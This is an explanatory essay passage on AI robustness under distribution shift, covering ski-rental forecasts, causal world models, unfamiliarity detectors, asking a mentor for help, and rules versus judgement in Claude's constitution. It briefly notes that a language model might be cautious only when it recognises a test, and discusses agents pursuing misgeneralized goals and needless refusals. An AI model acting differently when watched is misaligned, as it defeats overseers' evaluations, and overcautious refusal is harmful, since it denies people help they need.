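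If renting skis costs 1 unit a day and buying them costs b units, the best fixed rule without a forecast is the break-even rule: rent for the first b − 1 days and buy on day b. When b is 10, the worst case is a season of ten days or more. The skier then pays 9 units in rent and 10 for the skis, which is 1.9 times the 10 units it would have cost to buy them at the start. The ratio approaches 2 as the price of the skis rises.

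A skier who trusts the forecast completely buys skis at once if it predicts at least ten days and otherwise only rents. This costs as little as possible when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is five days and the season lasts 100, the skier pays 100 units instead of 10, and the ratio between those costs grows without limit as seasons get longer.

Kumar and colleagues therefore let the forecast move the purchase date without deciding everything. For some number λ between 0 and 1, the skier follows two rules, rounding the dates up to whole days:

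If the forecast is at least b days, buy on day λb.

If the forecast is shorter, buy on day b/λ.

The consistency is provably at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. For λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. If skis cost 10 units to buy and 1 unit a day to rent, the skier buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one. When a long forecast is correct, the skier pays 4 + 10 = 14 units instead of 10. The worst mistake is a short forecast followed by a season of at least 20 days, which costs the skier 19 + 10 = 29 units instead of 10.

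| Rule, with skis at 10 units | Highest ratio if the forecast is right | Highest ratio if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the forecast | 1 | No limit |
| λ = 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| λ = 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Break-even, ignoring the forecast | 1.9 | 1.9 |

When the forecast is for a long season, no fixed rule can avoid this trade-off. A skier who plans to buy on day k, no later than day b, pays k − 1 + b in total if the season reaches day k. The ratio of this cost to the lowest possible cost is 1 + (k − 1)/b if the season is long and 1 + (b − 1)/k if it ends on day k. Buying earlier lowers the first ratio and raises the second.

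After a short forecast, it may seem pointless to wait until day 20, because the break-even rule costs just as little if the season really is short. The delay helps when the forecast is slightly wrong. If the forecast is nine days and the season lasts 12, a skier with λ = 0.5 pays 12 units, while one who follows the break-even rule pays 19. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is also at most

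1 + λ + η / ((1 − λ) · OPT)

where η is the error of the forecast in days and OPT is the lowest possible cost, so small errors do only limited damage.

Choosing the purchase date at random gives better guarantees for the average cost. Without a forecast, the best achievable ratio falls from 2 to about 1.58. With a forecast and λ = 0.5, the consistency is about 1.27 and the robustness about 2.54 if skis cost many times the daily rent. These figures assume that whoever determines the length of the season can't react to the skier's random choice.

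The same idea works for a computer that has to run several jobs of unknown length and minimise the sum of their completion times. Without forecasts, switching between the jobs in turn guarantees a ratio of 2. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm has a consistency of 1/λ and a robustness of 2/(1 − λ). We would expect these ratios from giving a share λ of the machine's time to a schedule based on the forecasts and the rest to taking turns, since each then runs more slowly. With λ = 0.8, they are 1.25 and 10. But with only two jobs, taking turns already guarantees 4/3, as *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) points out, so forecasts can help less.

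Unlike a quantilizer's guarantee, which depends on a trusted distribution of actions, these guarantees require no assumption about how often or in what way the forecaster errs. They are therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable the forecast is. If the skier knew that 90% of long forecasts were right and that the season lasted only one day in the other 10%, buying at once after a long forecast would cost 10 units, while the rule with λ = 0.5 would cost an average of 12.7.

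The approach also needs a fallback that limits the loss. A skier can stop paying rent at any time by buying skis, and learns a little more about the season with each extra day. If the first mistake does irreversible harm, no later fallback can limit the damage. Most decisions about dangerous AI actions have no such fallback unless designers build one.

### Cues that stay reliable

Another way to prepare for a shift is to identify what will stay the same. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of an image classifier trained on images that show cows mostly on pasture and camels mostly on sand. It could wrongly learn that any animal on green grass is a cow.

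Suppose the training photos come from two countries. The background correctly separates cows from camels in 95% of photos from one country and 85% from the other, while the animal's shape does so in 80% of photos from each. A classifier that can use only one cue and minimises its average error will use the background, which is right 90% of the time. If the background is right in only 10% of zoo photos, the classifier will get the other 90% wrong.

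Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a description of the input for which one classifier is the best possible in every training environment. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) places it among many methods that try to learn features that are stable across environments. Suppose the training photos come from two countries, and the background indicates the correct label 95% of the time in one and 85% of the time in the other, while the object's shape does so 80% of the time in both. A classifier that uses the background should be more confident in the first country than in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. One that uses only the shape can be 80% confident everywhere, but it is on average ten percentage points less accurate as long as new photos resemble those in training. The method also needs environments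 in which the reliability of the misleading cue varies. If the background had been right 90% of the time in both countries, there would have been no way to tell from the data that it was less stable than the shape.

### What a robust agent must have learned

A cue often stays reliable because of the causal relationships between it and what it predicts. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others and how strongly. It therefore predicts both which variables tend to occur together and the effect of an intervention, in which something outside the system changes a variable.

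*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To keep making good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

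The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to give patients an antibiotic without examining them, and giving it is the better choice if more than 50% of them have an infection. In the ordinary ward an unknown share p is infected. Now imagine wards in which a contaminated drip has infected a random share t of the patients, and everything else is as before. The total share infected is

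t + (1 − t) · p

If a doctor who always makes the best decision starts giving the antibiotic at t = 37.5%, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 20%.

We can find the direction of a causal link in the same way. Suppose another drug has removed every patient's fever. If fever causes infections, fewer patients will now be infected, so the doctor will need a higher t before giving the antibiotic. If infections cause fever, the doctor will still switch at t = 37.5%. A doctor who chooses correctly in both kinds of ward must have information about the direction of the link, which the correlation between fever and infection doesn't provide.

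For an agent that is always optimal, the theorem recovers the whole causal model of everything that influences the outcome. If the agent has a small regret, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best decision after any such intervention, and an approximate one is enough for low regret.

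Their result depends on several assumptions. The agent's decision must not affect the environment, just as labeling a photo doesn't change the photo, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. The agent must also do well under every mixture of simple interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones it can't observe. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced ones, such as those where a variable changes how much the outcome varies but never its average.

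The agent is told which shift has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift needs at least as much knowledge.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is the range of shifts the agent must handle. No real agent can handle every intervention on every variable, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned a less complete model. The theorem is therefore more about what robustness requires than about how to achieve it. If it's impossible to tell from the training data whether fever causes infection or the reverse, no learner can guarantee good decisions in both kinds of ward, however much data of the same kind it gets. The impossibility results for adapting to a new domain depend on the same kind of ambiguity.

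### Extensions to acting agents

In most real tasks, an agent's actions change its environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to these agents, such as a factory robot that moves around and uses tools.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They prove that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned to predict what its actions do. Suppose a robot has to bet at the start on whether a sticky door will open in at most k of 100 attempts or in more than k, and then make the attempts. If its bet changes at around k = 30, the door probably opens about 30% of the time. With bets like this we can estimate the probability P of any result of any action, with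 an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. The failure rate δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible.

For n = 201 and δ = 10%, the largest possible error is about 5 percentage points if P is 50%. If P is 1%, the largest error is about 1 point, which is about as large as the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet this standard without knowing whether an accident happens in 2% of attempts or almost never. Richens and colleagues note that such agents need to model only the more common transitions, which is a problem if the rare ones have high stakes.

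Agents whose goals all depend on the next step don't need to have learned any of these probabilities. Handling a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar environment. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how two variables change together after each action, but if someone might interfere with one of the variables, the agent also needs to know which one influences the other.

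In practice, agents rarely do well on every goal. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, and all of them failed completely on some goals. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the result that requires only low average regret and also covers agents that can't observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that agents that act partly at random still need a model.

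These results show that someone could reconstruct a model from an agent's decisions, not that the agent consults a separate internal model when planning. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent distinguishes between states that its goals never test. An agent that does well on its training goals may therefore have learned nothing about a variable that matters only after a shift.

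Even if we know that an agent acts on a world model, there are limits to how well we can predict its decisions in a new environment from its past behaviour alone. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive such limits in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

Systems that learn an explicit world model can also be fragile. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested several of them and found that most planned much less successfully after even mild changes to their visual input. Average prediction error was a poor indicator of which plans would fail, since a model can predict most of a scene correctly and still be wrong about the part that matters for the plan.

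### The record of invariance methods

Tests of invariance methods have mostly been disappointing. According to *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2021 that well-tuned ordinary training did better than many specialised methods on image benchmarks. Later tests on WILDS, a collection of shifts from real applications, had similar results.

In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested whether models that use only causal features predict better in new domains. They took 16 prediction tasks on tabular data in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and selected the features that influence the outcome in each. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal ones, in both familiar and new domains. The causal models' accuracy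 didn't fall by less in new domains, either. Recent causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the selected causal features weren't stable, because their relationship to the outcome differed between domains, and that leaving out some stable non-causal features threw away useful information. This is a good reason not to treat the tests as refuting the theory, but it also means that someone who picks features because they are causes may still not get stable ones.

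The choice of benchmarks may explain much of the rest. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks don't include the shifts they are supposed to test, in which a misleading cue becomes harmful. In the cow example, if the background is right 90% of the time in training and 85% in the test, a classifier that uses it will still beat one that uses shape and is right 80% of the time. Such a test doesn't show how either classifier would do on the zoo photos.

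An average can also hide harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied benchmarks on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on new data. Within the new data, they found coherent groups of cases where the opposite was true. In some benchmarks, these groups made up more than half of the test set. Because the researchers searched for groups with this pattern, their results don't show how common it will be in deployment, but they do show that a model can improve on a benchmark as a whole while getting worse on a recognisable kind of case.

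The evidence therefore favours ordinary training on all available features when the deployment environment differs only moderately from the training environments. Invariance is worth its drawbacks if a cue that helps in training is likely to reverse in use and the reversal would do serious harm. Developers need test cases in which that cue has reversed to check whether a method is invariant to it, so they have to suspect the cue before deployment.

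## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and changing method

A designer can use a heuristic where it works and switch to another method where it doesn't. People who know several heuristics also have to choose which to use, and psychologists have not fully explained how they do it. To switch methods, an AI system needs both a detector that scores how unfamiliar each situation is and a better response to use when the score is high.

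Take the earlier shortcut, which errs in 1% of common situations and in every rare one, and the general method, which errs in 5% of both. Suppose a detector flags 90% of rare situations and, by mistake, 5% of common ones, and the system uses the general method whenever the detector flags something. If 1% of situations are rare, the expected losses per situation are:

| Method | Every error costs 1 unit | Errors in rare situations cost 100 units |
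|---|---|---|
| Shortcut everywhere | 0.020 | 1.010 |
| General method everywhere | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Switching | 0.013 | 0.157 |

Switching methods makes the fewest errors. But when failures in rare situations are very harmful, the general method is better, because the detector misses one rare situation in ten. Switching would be better in that case only if the detector caught more than about 96% of rare situations.

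### How detectors score unfamiliarity

Many detectors reuse a network that already does the task. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two common kinds of score. One is the network's confidence, usually the highest probability it gives to any label, with low confidence counting as a sign of unfamiliarity. The other uses the network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an input just before choosing a label. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far these features z are from the training average μ of the nearest class:

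d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary in training and how they vary together. If they vary independently, d² measures each feature's deviation in units of that feature's standard deviation. A deviation of 2 adds 4 to d² for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.04 for one with a standard deviation of 10.

Neither score directly measures whether an input comes from a new distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that usually distinguishes them. It may also be unsure about a blurry photo of an ordinary cat.

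Distance can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs when the network's features leave out what makes them different. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. The AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, was 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

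In larger networks, using only the most relevant features improved detection of unfamiliar images by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect, so a designer would have to know which kind to expect.

### How well detectors do

Developers can also fit a detector to examples of unfamiliar data. They usually test it on other images from the same collections, which can make it look much better than it is. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, instead tested detectors on whole collections excluded from the fitting. The table gives the AUROC of a linear detector fitted to the network's features, and of a simple score that needs no unfamiliar examples.

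| Familiar images | Fitted, usual test | Fitted, new collection | Simple score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector was worse than the simple score at spotting new kinds of unfamiliar images. It had mostly learned to recognise particular image collections. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not cause this problem.

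Results outside image classification can be much worse. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of materials and had been trained without certain groups, such as carbides. The best detector averaged an AUROC of 0.531 across 264 combinations of network, task and left-out group. Even a classifier given labels for which materials were unfamiliar averaged only 0.543, although it was almost perfect in a few cases. The networks' features therefore often contained little usable information for distinguishing unfamiliar materials from familiar ones.

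In 111 of the 264 combinations behind these averages, the network predicted the left-out group at least as accurately as the familiar materials, so missing the shift would have done no harm. Detectors based on distance or density tended to do better when the network's errors grew more, but they were still of limited practical use. Discarding the predictions that a detector flagged improved on random discarding by at most 37% as much as a perfect choice would have.

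Agents that act have the further problem that their choices affect what they observe next. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on an agent landing a simulated spacecraft. Several reliably detected distorted observations and sudden switches in conditions, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were hard to detect. A delayed observation can look normal, so a detector has to compare it with what should have followed from the agent's action.

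If unfamiliar situations are rare, even a good method of detecting them will raise mostly false alarms. A language model that can recognise tests might also be cautious only during them.

### Asking when mistakes are irreversible

After an alarm, a system can refuse to act, take a cautious action or ask someone. If the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when the chance of failure times the resulting loss exceeds the loss from asking. If the loss from a failure is 1,000 times as great as the loss from asking, the system should ask whenever its chance of failing is above 0.1%.

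If a single error is irreversible, trial and error can't replace asking for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent without help can't tell which is which. Most theories of learning avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or gets a fresh start from time to time.

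*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances in each round, so even small risks add up. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout.

In general, an agent provably has to keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate, or in the worst case it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty.

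The agent can ask less and less often under two further conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, and advice must carry over between similar situations. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a, the second condition is

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

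The right-hand side is the distance between the two situations times a constant L. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, reusing the mentor's advice from x′ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.2 percentage points. Under these conditions, Plaut, Zhu and Russell give an algorithm that asks for help in unfamiliar situations. As the number of rounds grows, its rate of asking falls towards zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor.

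Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards, in settings with infinitely many possible states and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same initial state, so an agent that enters an inescapable bad state doesn't count as successful just because it does as well as possible from there. Over time, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks the mentor for help less and less often.

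But it can take a very long time. With n numbers describing each state, the limit on the total shortfall after T steps grows like T to the power of (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Halving the limit on the average shortfall therefore takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps, ignoring smaller factors. That is 16 times as many when n is 1 and about four million times as many when n is 10.

The condition on similar situations is also hard to verify. If two situations are similar according to the chosen measure but differ in what matters, advice given for one can be dangerous in the other, and the agent has no reason to ask for more advice.

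### Agents that consult an expert

In the game CoinRun, for example, agents learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained with the coin in random places. They compared several rules for when to ask, with the agent asking equally often under each.

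Some rules made the agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results even when it asked very rarely. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the expert then stepped in earlier. Anomaly detectors did only about as well as random asking.

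To see how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the test levels themselves, which a developer normally couldn't do. The rule that used the screen asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the first agent's features asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), usually near ledges, where the coin often was. Both rules did far better than random asking. But the second rule's behaviour suggests that the agent's features contained no information about the coin, so a detector relying on them could not register that the coin had moved.

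*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. No method was consistently best across the 19 environments, and all remained far from the best possible results. Because the agents never encountered the expert or the test tasks in training, the researchers chose a rule by simulating the handover, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained one as the expert.

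Training a system on labelled examples of moments when it needs help can improve the timing of its requests. In tests of robots controlled by vision-language models, *INSIGHT* (2025) reports that a threshold on the model's uncertainty caught 82% of these moments, but only about a third of the resulting requests were justified. A detector trained on detailed labels caught 78%, and 80% of its requests were justified. These tests used situations similar to those in training.

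Language-model agents can ask questions in ordinary words, but they also have to notice what they don't know. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. An agent could get the missing information by asking a specific question.

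Four leading models from early 2026 solved at least 86% of the database tasks and about two-thirds or more of the programming tasks when they were given all the information. When they had to decide what to ask, the best result was under 40% on database tasks and about 10% on programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, but missing one gap was enough to fail a task. Asking everything at the start didn't solve the problem, because the model found only 11% of the gaps when it could read the task description but not explore the database.

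An agent can also ask too many questions. If it asks 50 to fill four of five gaps, it may take up more of a person's time than it saves. The benchmark therefore also scores what share of an agent's questions are relevant. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to balance filling gaps with keeping its questions relevant. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in a domain it hadn't trained on, so training can partly correct poor judgement about asking.

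### When the cautious response does harm

Detecting an unfamiliar situation helps only if the system has a better method to switch to. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026), a simulated robot could switch from its ordinary controller to specialists for a torso three or five times as heavy. When friction changed, the system kept the ordinary controller in about 99% of cases, and its score stayed above 900. When the researchers weakened the robot's joints, its score was only about 62 with or without the specialists. With a torso twice as heavy, the system mostly used the specialists and did slightly worse on average, but the results varied too much for a firm conclusion.

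Designers often choose doing nothing as the fallback, but this can be dangerous. A driverless car that stops whenever it detects something strange may stop on a level crossing. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through an operation may do more harm than one that completes a slightly uncertain cut. For such situations, a designer has to compare the expected loss from acting with the expected loss from waiting, which depends partly on how long help takes to arrive.

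Anthropic's rules for its Claude models allow for a change of method in some cases. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that Claude can end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, but not if the user shows signs of a crisis and might hurt someone. Companies that let Claude control dangerous equipment must ensure that a qualified person can stop it and that the equipment goes into a safe state if the AI disconnects. The second requirement makes switching off safer because the fallback is prepared in advance.

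Excessive caution can also harm people in ordinary conversations. Someone who asks about a symptom and is told only to see a doctor may not learn that they need to go to hospital immediately. In *Anthropic*, onepercentrule notes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude says unhelpfulness isn't automatically safe, and adds that the company has a commercial interest in this view. The company does have that interest, but excessive caution can cause harm regardless.

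### What people would want in a new situation

Asking for help assumes that the person asked has an answer. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a case where they may not. An AI system that runs a company has learned from examples of good and bad decisions and their effects on the share price. It starts making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. As the AI planned, the government bans the bears and the company closes, but shareholders who received the prototypes gain friends, excellent assistants and social status.

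Most people have no ready opinion about whether this is good. They have firm preferences about situations they have met or imagined, and can extend these to the new case by comparing it to pets, medical research or slavery. But their answer may depend on which comparison they think of first and how they hear about the case. Armstrong therefore calls human values in new situations under-defined, but not undefined, because people can still rule out many terrible answers. The mentor in the formal results has a fixed policy for every situation, whereas a person asked about the teddy bears might have to develop one on the spot.

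Stuart Armstrong calls the breakdown of familiar concepts "model splintering". Concept extrapolation means extending a concept sensibly to situations where its usual features no longer occur together. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview by Daniel Filan, he gives the example of an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". Once the AI finds that it can change the words without changing the faces, it should produce several candidates for its goal, such as smiling faces or the word "happy", rather than keep the one it happened to learn.

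The AI could then look for an action that does reasonably well under every plausible candidate. Suppose the candidates are happy people and videos of happy people, and the same resources produce one unit of value by the first standard or 1,000 by the second. An AI that adds the two scores would make only videos. Armstrong suggests adding logarithms as one possibility. If x is the share of resources spent on people, the AI then maximises

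log x + log(1,000 · (1 − x))

and spends half on each, because neither goal can make up for getting nothing on the other.

Filan objects that any value can be extended in far too many ways. Someone who wants a high bank balance might want it to be high forever, or to be high until the Bitcoin blockchain (a constantly growing record) reaches a certain length and low after that. Both goals fit everything the person has done so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two goals are exact opposites, so a compromise between them gives no guidance.

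Armstrong replies that nothing in people's behaviour suggests such a reversal, and that people would reject it if asked. An AI could therefore give more weight to extensions that are simple and that fit people's views about how their values should develop. A learner making predictions needs the same kind of bias to rule out strange rules that fit the data. This bias deals well with arbitrary reversals, but in the teddy-bear case each answer has some support in values people already hold, so simplicity may not decide between them. Armstrong also accepts that compromise fails when plausible values are truly opposed.

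Armstrong thinks asking people is only a stopgap for current systems, and that the harder task is to include the right extension among the candidates. Nobody has shown that this works for values as complicated as human ones. He expects experiments, more than theory, to show how hard it is.

### Written rules and judgement

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles such as "keep your promises". At the critical level, they choose these principles and decide what to do when principles conflict or a case is very unusual. Hare thought people should choose everyday principles for the cases they are likely to meet, so a contrived example in which a principle gives a bad result is not a good reason to abandon it. Such a principle is a heuristic, and its value V(h; P) depends on how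 common the cases are in which it gives a bad result.

Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who could use critical thinking for every decision. Real people have limited time and information, and they easily convince themselves that their case is an exception. They therefore need principles that they don't reconsider every time breaking one looks attractive.

*Claude's constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and others, sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. It relies mainly on judgement, so that Claude can weigh the relevant considerations and find the best action even in cases that rules fail to anticipate. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in unforeseen situations. The company therefore reserves absolute rules, which it calls hard constraints, for a few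 especially high-stakes behaviours. The Decoder reports Anthropic's example of a rule that could backfire, which is to always recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions. A model trained on this rule might learn to care more about following rules than about helping.

Rules and judgement aren't sharply divided. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, quotes a passage saying that honesty isn't a hard constraint but should work much like one. The legal scholar Yuval Shany points out in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that many of the constitution's broad principles come with examples and a ranking of priorities, which make them more concrete.

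Under the January 2026 text, Claude should also treat a response as a policy. Claude usually can't verify who is writing, so it should imagine everyone who could plausibly send the same message in that context and consider which response would be best overall. Suppose 1,000 people send a question, 999 of them gain one unit each from an answer, and one uses it to do harm. Answering is the better policy if the harm is below 999 units, even though it is the wrong response to that one person. This is an average-case objective, with the likely senders as the expected distribution.

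Hare and Anthropic differ most clearly on unusual cases. Hare thinks such cases may call for setting a principle aside, at least for someone able to think clearly. Anthropic also prefers judgement in most unusual cases, but its hard constraints apply however unusual the case is.

The argument for such rules is that a system makes mistakes when it tries to detect exceptions. Suppose one case in 100,000 is a true exception, and the system always recognises it but also mistakes one in every 1,000 ordinary cases for an exception. About 100 of every 101 apparent exceptions are then mistakes. Allowing exceptions is worthwhile only if the benefit of breaking the rule in a true exception is more than 100 times the harm of breaking it by mistake. That is very unlikely for a rule against helping with a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

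Attackers strengthen the argument for rules without exceptions. If a rule permits a forbidden action for a good enough reason, attackers can keep inventing reasons until one works, which makes false exceptions far more common in use than in testing. A more persuasive story doesn't help them against a rule that allows no exceptions.

A rule that allows no exceptions gives a bad result whenever a true exception arises. It is therefore best suited to actions where a mistake would be catastrophic and refusing usually does little harm. The rule about professional help doesn't meet this standard, because people often discuss emotions without needing a professional, and a needless referral does only limited harm.

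Even an absolute rule needs interpretation when its concepts splinter. For example, a rule against killing people doesn't settle whether a system may switch off the teddy bears, however firmly the system follows it. Armstrong points out that human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because humans are clearly distinct from other animals, and that this would be much harder if Neanderthals were still alive.
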